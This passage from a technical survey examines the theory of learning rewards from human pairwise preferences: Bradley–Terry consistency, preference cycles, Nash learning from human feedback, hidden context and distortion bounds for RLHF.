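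The proof uses the fact that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins if every pair has the same number of labels. With many labels per pair, this gives the Borda ranking. With one label per pair, a response's total is the number of opponents it beat, so the fit gives the Copeland ranking, which orders responses by their number of majority wins. A response that won all its comparisons ranks first, since every other response lost at least once.

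But with one label per pair, the "majority" is just one annotator's choice. In the example, if an independently chosen random annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time.

| Labels for each pair | Response with the highest score |
|---|---|
| One label from each of the five annotators | B |
| One label from a randomly chosen annotator | A 36% of the time, B 40%, three-way tie 24% |
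| The majority choice of all five | A |

The problem gets worse with more responses. A response that 60% of people prefer to each of eight rivals wins all eight single-label comparisons only 1.7% of the time. Real reward models also share parameters across prompts. If a model treats many prompts like this one as the same, it effectively pools their labels, and the fit moves back toward the Borda ranking. So the theorem shows that the reward agrees with the labels in the dataset, which may differ from what most people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a result of limited annotation budgets.

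To secure consistency in general, they propose collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority choice. With p_ij as the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1\big[p_{ij}>\tfrac12\big]\,\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the majority prefers i and 0 otherwise. If every annotator has a complete ranking and no pair is tied, minimizing this loss gives the Copeland ranking. That ranking satisfies both forms of consistency above, puts a response first if more than half of annotators rank it first, and never ranks a response below one that everyone considers worse. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent training pipelines already reduce labels to majority votes. Xiao and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs many more annotators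 and labels.

Majority labels also discard the strength of each preference, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same training example. If a response wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps improving as its score rises, so no finite score is optimal. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing their order, but the size of the penalty then helps determine the gaps between scores.

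### What one score per response makes possible

Defenders also have practical reasons for keeping a scalar reward. Choosing among 500 responses takes 500 evaluations of a reward model, while a model that compares two responses at a time would need 124,750 comparisons to cover every pair. Comparing each response with a few fixed references would require fewer comparisons, but developers would have to choose the references.

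Developers can also reuse a reward model to rank responses from one language model, train another, and filter data for a third. Sun and colleagues argue that methods without an explicit reward model make it hard or impossible to improve responses at inference time. They considered a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one wins. It would satisfy their statistical theory, but it would not give each response its own score, and its prediction might change if the responses were swapped.

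A separate reward model is also easier to audit. Before any policy trains on it, testers can check whether it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, or whether padding an answer raises its score. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models, but warns that existing evaluations may not correspond to how well the models work in alignment. Reusing a reward model has a similar limit, because when Bradley–Terry is false, a reward fitted to one language model's responses may rank another's badly.

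### The same order, different policies

The order argument is weaker when training includes a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then depends on the gaps between scores. In the following example, the rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same order and the same range, and β = 1.

| Response | Starting probability | r₁ | Optimal policy for r₁ | r₂ | Optimal policy for r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3 | 59% | 3 | 32% |
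| B | 30% | 1 | 24% | 2.5 | 58% |
| C | 60% | 0 | 18% | 0 | 10% |

Best-of-N selects the same responses under both rewards, but the KL-penalized policy mostly produces A under r₁ and B under r₂. If r₁ is the true reward, training on r₂ instead of r₁ lowers the penalized objective from 1.23 to 0.96. Order consistency doesn't prevent this drop, because r₂ orders every pair correctly.

An error that scales every gap by the same factor is harmless, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway. An error that changes the relative size of the gaps is harder to correct. In the earlier example of annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, the true gap of 3 shrinks by 24%, but a true gap of 1 would shrink by only 11%, so no single β restores both.

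*RRC* (2026) finds the same dependence in training methods that sample several responses to a prompt and standardize their rewards before each update. Standardizing removes the effect of adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant, but the relative gaps between rewards still determine the relative sizes of the updates. If the sample contains A, B and C once each, B's standardized reward is −0.27 under r₁ and +0.51 under r₂. The update therefore discourages B under r₁ and encourages it under r₂, although B ranks second under both.

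Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the order of responses isn't all that matters, and argue that a language model's probabilities matter more. They suggest that if three of five annotators prefer one answer and two prefer another, the model should produce the answers 60% and 40% of the time. A majority label identifies the more popular answer but doesn't record that 60% of annotators preferred it.

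### Relying on order with a penalty

Defenders can reply that if the penalty is weak enough, the reward's order decides the outcome again. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves that, for its own training objective, a small enough β lets the policy follow the reward's order despite any finite bias in the starting model. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about the top response in standard RLHF. In the example, A becomes the most likely response when β is below 1.67 under r₁ or below 0.46 under r₂.

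The gaps still determine how small β must be. If the starting model produced B a million times as often as A, the half-point gap in r₂ would require a β below 0.036. Such a weak penalty removes much of the protection against responses that the reward model overrates. This protection matters because a reward model that orders most pairs correctly can still badly overrate a few unusual responses.

Another reply is to change the penalty. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL term with a different measure of distance from the starting model. The best policy then samples only from the top 1/M of the starting model's responses by score, where the developer chooses M. With M = 2.5, the top 40% in the example consists of A and B, so the policy produces A 25% of the time and B 75% under either reward. Ordinary best-of-N also depends only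 on how the reward ranks the responses, and it needs no retraining, but the system must generate and score N responses for every prompt.

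## The case that no reward may exist

The argument from order assumes that the responses have an order. That assumption fails in the earlier example, where three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward agrees with all three majorities.

If the three annotators compare all pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives all three the same score. It predicts a 50% preference rate for pairs where the true rate is 67%. Training on this reward doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three responses, so a language model that produced A nine times as often as B before training still does afterwards.

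One person can also have cyclic preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) cites May's 1954 observation about choices that depend on several features. Suppose three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on tone; and C, A, B on brevity. An annotator who picks whichever response is better on two of the three criteria will always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

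### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to drop the reward and define the best policy by preferences alone. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses, and estimates the probability 𝒫(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Averaging over the responses that two policies produce gives 𝒫(π ≻ π′), the probability that a person prefers π's response to π′'s. The target is

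$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The game treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that some policy guarantees at least half. This policy, called the Nash policy, exists whether or not the preferences contain a cycle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the minimax winner, a term from social choice theory.

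With the three annotators, the Nash policy produces each response one-third of the time. Against A, it ties when it produces A, and wins 33% of the time with B and 67% with C, for an average of 50%. The same holds against B and C. Any uneven mix loses to at least one of the three responses. For example, if a policy produces A more often than B, C beats it more than half the time.

In an uneven cycle, the Nash policy produces each response in proportion to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. In the earlier example, annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The Nash policy therefore produces C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each. C gets the largest share because a policy that often produced B would lose badly to A, and one that often produced A would lose to C. The Bradley–Terry fit instead ranked A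 or B first, depending on which pairs the annotators compared.

### Why model preferences directly

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe replacing pairwise preferences with one reward per response as an approximation. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of beating a fixed policy μ, minus a KL penalty of weight τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimal policy as

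$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

IPO therefore works for any preferences, cyclic or not, but it still gives each response one number. When μ is the starting model, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this number as an ordinary RLHF reward, the response's average win rate against that model. A Bradley–Terry fit to pairs from the same model ranks responses by the same win rate, so the two methods agree on the order but differ on the gaps between scores. If every label favors A over B, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the score gap grows, and DPO can drift toward always producing A. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO multiplies the odds between two responses by at most e^{1/τ}.

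Munos and colleagues go further and let the opponent vary. A pairwise model can represent any table of preferences, including cycles and the earlier case of 80%, 80% and 60%. Munos and colleagues also prove that whenever Bradley–Terry fails, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy supplied the responses, while the probability that a person prefers A to B does not. Developers could therefore keep extending a preference model as they collect comparisons of new responses, whereas they would need to refit a reward model. This advantage holds exactly only with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. If nobody has compared A with B, a pairwise model has no product rule for calculating the missing probability, so its estimate depends on how the network generalizes.

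Their other argument concerns disagreement among people. Suppose one group always prefers B to A, a second always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the first group makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, the Nash policy produces A and B 33.8% of the time each and C 32.3% of the time. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the rest, so a policy that only maximizes reward always produces A. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, that policy would always produce B.

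The KL penalty removes most of this contrast. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.01 for A, 0 for C and −0.01 for B. If β = 0.1 and the starting model produces all three equally often, the reward-trained policy produces A 37% of the time, C 33% and B 30%.

### Cycles under random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward score y above y′ whenever more than half of the labelers prefer y. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and each response's place in the ranking can serve as its score. By this standard, the 80%, 80% and 60% example has a reward, although no scores reproduce its percentages. Liu and colleagues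 also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to rule out cycles.

Their probability results use a model of random rankings. Each of m labelers independently draws a ranking of all n responses from the Plackett–Luce model, in which response i has the weight λ_i = exp(r_i) and tends to rank higher the larger its weight. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture. With at least three labelers and weights between two fixed positive limits,

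$$\Pr(\text{some cycle exists})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2 n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem needs a third labeler because, with only two, a strict majority requires both to agree, and unanimous preferences can't form a cycle.

The chance rises so fast because the number of triples that could form a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses. With three labelers and equal weights, three responses form a cycle only if the labelers hold three different rotations of the same ranking, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so the expected number of cycles of three is 6.7. The n responses can be split into about n/3 triples that share no response. These triples are independent, so the probability that none of them forms a cycle shrinks exponentially with n.

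A Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other, also becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of labelers m, its probability shrinks in proportion to n^{1−m/⌈m/2⌉}, up to logarithmic factors. With three labelers the rate is 1/√n, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves the chance. With five it is n^{−2/3}, and with any even number it is 1/n. Their explicit upper bound is much weaker than this rate suggests. For three labelers and equal weights, the bound falls below 100% only beyond about 10³⁰ responses. Their simulations, however, match the predicted rate at practical sizes.

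These results matter for Nash learning too. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the Nash policy produces a single response if a Condorcet winner exists and otherwise mixes at least three. They conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve minority preferences where reward maximization would settle on one response.

### Where those cycles come from

The random-ranking model has a true reward. Liu and colleagues show that drawing a ranking from it is equivalent to giving each response i an independent exponential random time with rate λ_i and ranking the responses from shortest time to longest. Response i then comes before response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ_i. Preferences in the population the labelers come from therefore follow Bradley–Terry exactly and contain no cycles, which appear only when a finite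 panel votes.

For instance, suppose one response has weight 99 and each of 10,000 rivals has weight 1. Then 99% of people prefer the first response to any given rival. If three labelers vote on each pair, a majority prefers the rival in 0.03% of pairs, so on average about three rivals beat the first response. With five labelers, the average drops to 0.1.

When all weights are equal, adding labelers doesn't remove the cycles, but it shrinks the majorities that form them. With 10,001 labelers, a typical majority is within about half a percentage point of 50%. When weights differ, the constants in the theorem depend on the number of labelers, and adding labelers makes a cycle among any fixed set of responses less likely. Three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1 form a cycle 2.5% of the time with three labelers and less than 0.05% of the time with 101.

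A cycle in a panel's majority preferences is a problem if the developer wants to satisfy the panel itself, because no reward can agree with all of its majorities. If the panel is instead a sample of the users the developer wants to satisfy, the cycle is sampling error and the Bradley–Terry scores are the right target.

The theorem also counts every cycle equally, however small its majorities or bad its responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 51% of people prefer the first response to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. A fourth response is preferred to each of these by 51% to 53%. No reward agrees with every majority, but a Bradley–Terry fit with every pair compared equally often still ranks the fourth response first and comes within about two points of all six percentages. The Nash policy also always produces the fourth response.

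Independent random rankings poorly describe annotators who largely agree. If the weights are 100, 10 and 1, so that people prefer each response to the next with odds of 10 to 1, three labelers produce a cycle in only about one of every 14,000 panels. The theorem overcomes such agreement by increasing the number of responses. Because all weights stay between fixed limits, many responses must eventually have nearly equal weights, and labelers choose between those almost at random. Liu and colleagues let a minority of labelers hold arbitrary rankings when they bound the chance of a Condorcet winner, but the rest must still draw theirs independently from the model.

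Other kinds of agreement prevent cycles altogether. If more than half the annotators share one ranking, majority preferences match that ranking for any number of responses. Cycles are also impossible when an odd number of annotators differ only in their ideal answer length and each prefers whichever response is closer to it. The majority then always agrees with the annotator whose ideal length is the median, so its preferences form that person's ranking.

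A real cycle in the population requires large groups to hold rotated rankings, as the three annotators do. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They treat every mixture as equally likely, so only measurements of real preferences can show how common cycles are.

### What a Nash guarantee promises

In practice, the Nash objective also includes a KL penalty, which Munos and colleagues apply to both players. They prove that the penalized game has exactly one Nash policy, π*_τ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium of game theory, in which players choose better options more often but not always. For any rival π′, the definition of the equilibrium gives

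$$\mathcal P(\pi'\succ\pi^*_\tau)\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

A rival policy can therefore beat the Nash policy more than half the time, but only by moving further from the starting model than the Nash policy does. This result is defined without a true reward, so it still has a meaning when preferences form a cycle, a case in which the standard theorem's error and optimal policy are undefined.

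Finding the Nash policy is harder than maximizing a fixed reward, because a policy that keeps switching to the best reply to its current response can cycle. In the three-annotator example, it would move from A to C to B and back to A. Swamy and colleagues train one policy against itself, rewarding each response by the share of the policy's other responses that it beats. They prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the minimax winner as T grows, if the learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

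Storing many old language models takes a lot of memory, so Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy converges. Each step blends the current policy with the starting model, then raises the probability of responses that often beat the blend's. After T steps, the KL divergence between the penalized Nash policy and the current one is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

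That theorem assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every response. A learner with human labels must also estimate the preferences, which brings back a form of the realizability assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Ye and colleagues analyze learning from data by assuming that the preference model belongs to a finite class of functions. If the preference model is badly estimated, its Nash policy can lose to many other policies when real people judge the responses.

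Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, for tasks that run over many steps, finding an optimal policy need not be much harder without rewards than with them. If people's preferences compare individual states and actions, and the way the system moves between states meets a standard condition, then some optimal policy needs no memory of earlier steps. A computer can find it exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

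### Where the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy differ

If Bradley–Terry holds and nothing restricts the policy, the response with the highest score beats every other, so the reward-maximizing policy and the Nash policy both choose it. Munos and colleagues show that the two policies can differ once there is a constraint. In their example, three responses follow Bradley–Terry with scores of 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the policy must produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Producing the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third gives the highest average score, 0.73. But people prefer the third response to this mixture 50.5% of the time, so the Nash policy always produces the third.

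The disagreement arises because a score gap can grow without limit while a win probability can't exceed 1. A KL penalty has the same effect as the constraint. For two responses that the starting model produces equally often, a score gap of r gives odds of exp(r/β) under the reward objective and exp((σ(r) − ½)/τ) under the Nash objective. With β = 1 and τ = 0.25, the two odds are nearly equal when the gap is small.

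| Score gap | People who prefer the better response | Odds under the reward objective | Odds under the Nash objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 | 7.4 |

If the last gap reflects a dangerous answer that almost everyone rejects, the Nash policy still produces it 12% of the time. A smaller τ would lower that figure but also amplify weak preferences. But the cap limits the damage when a learned preference is far too strong.

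Policies compared by win rate can also form a cycle even when preferences between responses don't. Munos and colleagues give each response a number from 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A reward still exists here, namely the number itself, and the Nash policy always produces 9.

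The Nash policy is chosen for its win rate against its worst opponent, so it can win less often than another policy against a typical one. In the cycle of 90%, 60% and 60%, always producing A beats an even mix of the three responses 60% of the time, while the Nash policy beats that mix only 50% of the time. A developer who knows which system users will compare with the new one may prefer the policy that wins more often against it. Winning half of all comparisons also doesn't ensure that people get the most benefit on average. Distortion measures how far a policy falls short of that.

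The Nash policy doesn't preserve minority preferences in general, either. Swamy and colleagues object that when two halves of a population prefer different responses, a small error in the reward can mean that one half never gets the response it prefers. At an exact tie, any mix of the two responses is a Nash policy. But if 51% of people prefer one of them, the Nash policy without a KL penalty produces that response every time, so the other 49% never get theirs.

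## The case that averaging over annotators is the fault

Critics who blame pooling argue that even if each person follows Bradley–Terry, one model fitted to everyone's labels may not capture what people want on average. The main problem, in their view, is that a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy can therefore always give the response that 51% of people prefer, however much the choice matters to the other 49%.

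Suppose each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))). The sharpness η sets how reliably people choose the response they value more, and in this example it is 10 for everyone.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| All, on average | 0.48 | 0.60 | 58% |

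A wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, but B has the higher average utility. Bradley–Terry fits that 58% exactly by scoring A 0.34 points above B, while average utility puts B 1.2 points ahead on the same scale. A policy that only maximizes the fitted reward always produces A. The Nash policy without a penalty does too, so modeling pairs directly doesn't help.

The error comes from averaging logistic curves, which flatten as the gap grows. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their probability of choosing B can't exceed 1. If the minority's gap were 0.5 instead of 1, A's win rate would change by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the gap were 0.3, A would have the higher average utility, but its win rate would still be only 59%.

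Adding more users would not reveal the mistake. A would also win 58% of comparisons if everyone valued it just 0.034 above B, so with one label per user the two populations would produce the same data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that this ambiguity arises under every link function except a straight line.

Pooling can also break the product rule, as in the earlier example of annotators who care about either accuracy or tone. But a good fit does not prove that the scores are average utilities. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), comparison data follow Bradley–Terry exactly when every response has a positive number h such that A's wins over B and B's wins over A are in the ratio h(A) to h(B). Developers can produce such data without anyone judging the responses, by drawing every winner from a "good" generator and,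 independently, every loser from a "bad" one. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, and each response's score is the log of how many times more likely the good generator is to produce it than the bad one.

### Strong preferences count for less

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) work out whose preferences dominate a pooled fit when rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed. The fitted weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' own weights, where each user counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99% of the time.

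Their conclusion that the pooled fit ignores users with extremely strong preferences is stronger than their formula supports. Strong preferences also mean large weights, which offset the small variance, so a user's influence rises toward a limit as their preferences get stronger. If one user's score gaps have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have a standard deviation of 10, the second user has about 1.9 times the first's influence, compared with ten times under a plain average.

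### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

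When every pair of responses is compared equally often, the pooled reward ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this score is a response's percentile among all responses in each hidden context, averaged over contexts. Average utility also reflects how far apart the responses are in utility, as well as their order.

The rankings by average utility and by Borda score agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response and small differences between the noise terms are possible. They can disagree when some responses divide people more than others. In one of the paper's simulations, responses carry numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its number. For a response at 0.8 or above, half the users value it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average utility is still its number. Response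 0.9 beats every response below 0.8 half the time, which gives it a Borda score of 0.5. Response 0.7 has a lower average utility but ranks higher, with a Borda score of 0.8. The rewards learned from this data closely followed the Borda scores.

A Borda ranking also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example with five annotators, B has the highest Borda score although three of them rank the responses A, B, C. If those three falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6.

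### A distribution in place of a score

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

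The spread is visible in the pattern of wins, because a divisive response wins close to half its comparisons whether its opponents are good or bad. For example, if A's mean is 1 point above B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3 and B's is still 0.5, A wins only 63%. The spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so collecting more labels does not remove it.

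To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues divide the variance of the mean scores by the total variance. This ratio, r², is close to 1 if the text of the responses explains most of the variation in the scores. They tested the measure on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained models on each half and on both together, and the combined data did not indicate which standard applied to which pair.

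| Training labels | Standard reward prefers the jailbroken response | Standard reward picks the more helpful response | r², normal version | r², list version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

A jailbroken response is harmful help that a model gives because of a trick prompt. In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so the method detected the mixture. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, so developers need a baseline to interpret it.

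The next step was to rank responses by the first percentile of their score distributions, which penalizes responses that score well by one standard and badly by the other. With the list version, the share of prompts where the model preferred the jailbroken response fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. With the normal version, it fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by 2 points. The experiment scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. It also used reward models and jailbreaks from 2023, so its percentages are no guide to current systems.

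### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much harm pooling can do. In their model, users have utilities between 0 and 1 and follow Bradley–Terry with a shared sharpness η. Each user compares one or more randomly drawn pairs, and the number of users is unlimited. A method's distortion is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the method's policy}} .$$

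A perfect method has a distortion of 1. In the 80/20 example, a policy that always produces A has a ratio of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25.

Most of the bounds depend on one quantity:

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}} .$$

The numerator is the slope of the win probability at a utility gap of 0, and the denominator is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. If the win probability rose in a straight line with the gap, the slopes would be equal and D would be 1. At a sharpness of 10, a gap of 0.01 moves the win rate 2.5 points from 50%, while a gap of 1 moves it 50 points. The weak preference therefore counts five times as much relative to its size, and D(10) is 5.0.

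This imbalance leads to a lower bound for every method. Suppose η is 10, and 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Their preferences cancel out, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other. But if each user provides only one comparison, the data look like coin flips, so a method can only guess which response is special. With many responses, it will almost always guess wrong.

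With several comparisons per user, a method could look for patterns in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that even then, the bound applies to any method that is no more likely than a random pick to choose a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Both RLHF and Nash learning satisfy this condition.

Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D(η). The proof uses a straight-line bound on the win probability. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

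$$\sigma(\eta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v .$$

Because the bound is linear, it also holds for averages over users and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If u is the Nash policy's average utility and v is that highest average utility, the right side of the bound must be at least zero, so v/u is at most D(η).

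RLHF without a KL penalty always produces the response with the highest Borda score. A Borda score compares two responses through their results against other responses, so the proof of the upper bound on RLHF's distortion uses the straight-line bound twice, which gives D(η)². DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(η) | at least D(η) |
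| RLHF | at most D(η)²; at least about η for large η | at least exponential in η; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | D(η) | D(η) |

Gölz and colleagues suppose, for example, that users comparing a response they value at 0 with one they value at 1 choose the worse one 1% of the time. The sharpness is then about 4.6, and Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. The upper bound for RLHF without a limit guarantees only 18%.

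### Why a KL limit can hurt RLHF

The exponential bound comes from a reward that is wrong for the only responses the policy can produce. Suppose η is 10. Of every 10,000 users, 9,998 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, and the other two value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.0245% of the time, compared with 0.0223%), because those two users nearly always choose B over C.

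If C appears in the comparisons 30,000 times as often as A or B, the fitted reward depends almost entirely on matches against C, and it ranks B above A. This does no harm if the policy can produce C. But suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and C almost never, and the KL limit is too tight to change that. RLHF then produces B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, although it could have produced A, whose average of 0.1 is about 500 times higher. Gölz and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind the ratio grows exponentially with η. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the ratio can be arbitrarily large at any fixed η.

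The example requires data dominated by a response that the starting model almost never produces. The exponential bound no longer applies when the pairs come from the starting model. RLHF's worst case in that setting is an open question, and the only known lower bound is the one for the case without a limit.

Nash learning avoids the problem because its opponents are under the same KL limit, so it has to do well against policies that choose between A and B. The guarantee also covers the penalized version used in practice, which achieves at least 1/D(η) of the average utility of any policy no further from the starting model. Nash learning has an optimal worst case, but it isn't better than RLHF in every population, and in the 80/20 example it does no better.

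### Asking the same person again

The lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per user. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask what happens if each user compares the same two options on the same task d times. If the user chooses A with probability p each time, then

$$\eta\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k} .$$

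The term p^k is the chance that the user chooses A k times in a row. With d answers from each user, a method can estimate the first d terms without bias and average them over users. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so if average utilities differ by at least ε, the number of answers needed per user grows with log(1/ε). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate, even with unlimited users. A more obvious method is to estimate each user's utility gap within its possible range and then average the estimates. This can need on the order of 1/ε² answers per user, because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them.

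The logarithmic term has a hidden constant that depends on sharpness. In the 80/20 example, the minority chooses B so reliably that the terms for its members shrink very slowly, and an average of the first d terms favors A until d reaches 31. In the paper's synthetic tests, a version that stops at a random point used 1 to 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average, but some users had to answer many more.

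The theory also treats repeated answers as independent draws, but a person who sees the same pair 31 times will probably remember their first answer. Existing data rarely contain such repetitions. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people compare anonymous language models. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person. Other signals may help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* mentions response time as one clue to how strongly people feel.

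### Whether average utility is the right target

The distortion bounds assume that one person's utility can be weighed against another's. In the 80/20 example, A would be the better response if the majority's utilities counted more than 2.5 times as much as the minority's. Aouad and colleagues defend the average with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on rational choice. Those conditions alone don't set the weights.

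Assuming that everyone has the same sharpness determines which option has the higher average utility, because under that assumption consistent choices count as evidence of strong feelings. Someone may reliably choose British spelling without caring much about it. If the minority had a sharpness of 100 and preferred B by only 0.1, they would make the same choices as before, but A would have the higher average utility, and asking them again could not distinguish the two cases.

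Counting intensity also lets small groups outweigh large ones. If the majority prefers A by 0.1 and everyone else prefers B by 1, B wins once the minority exceeds 9.1% of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and in such cases the Borda ranking's tendency to discount extremes may be an advantage.

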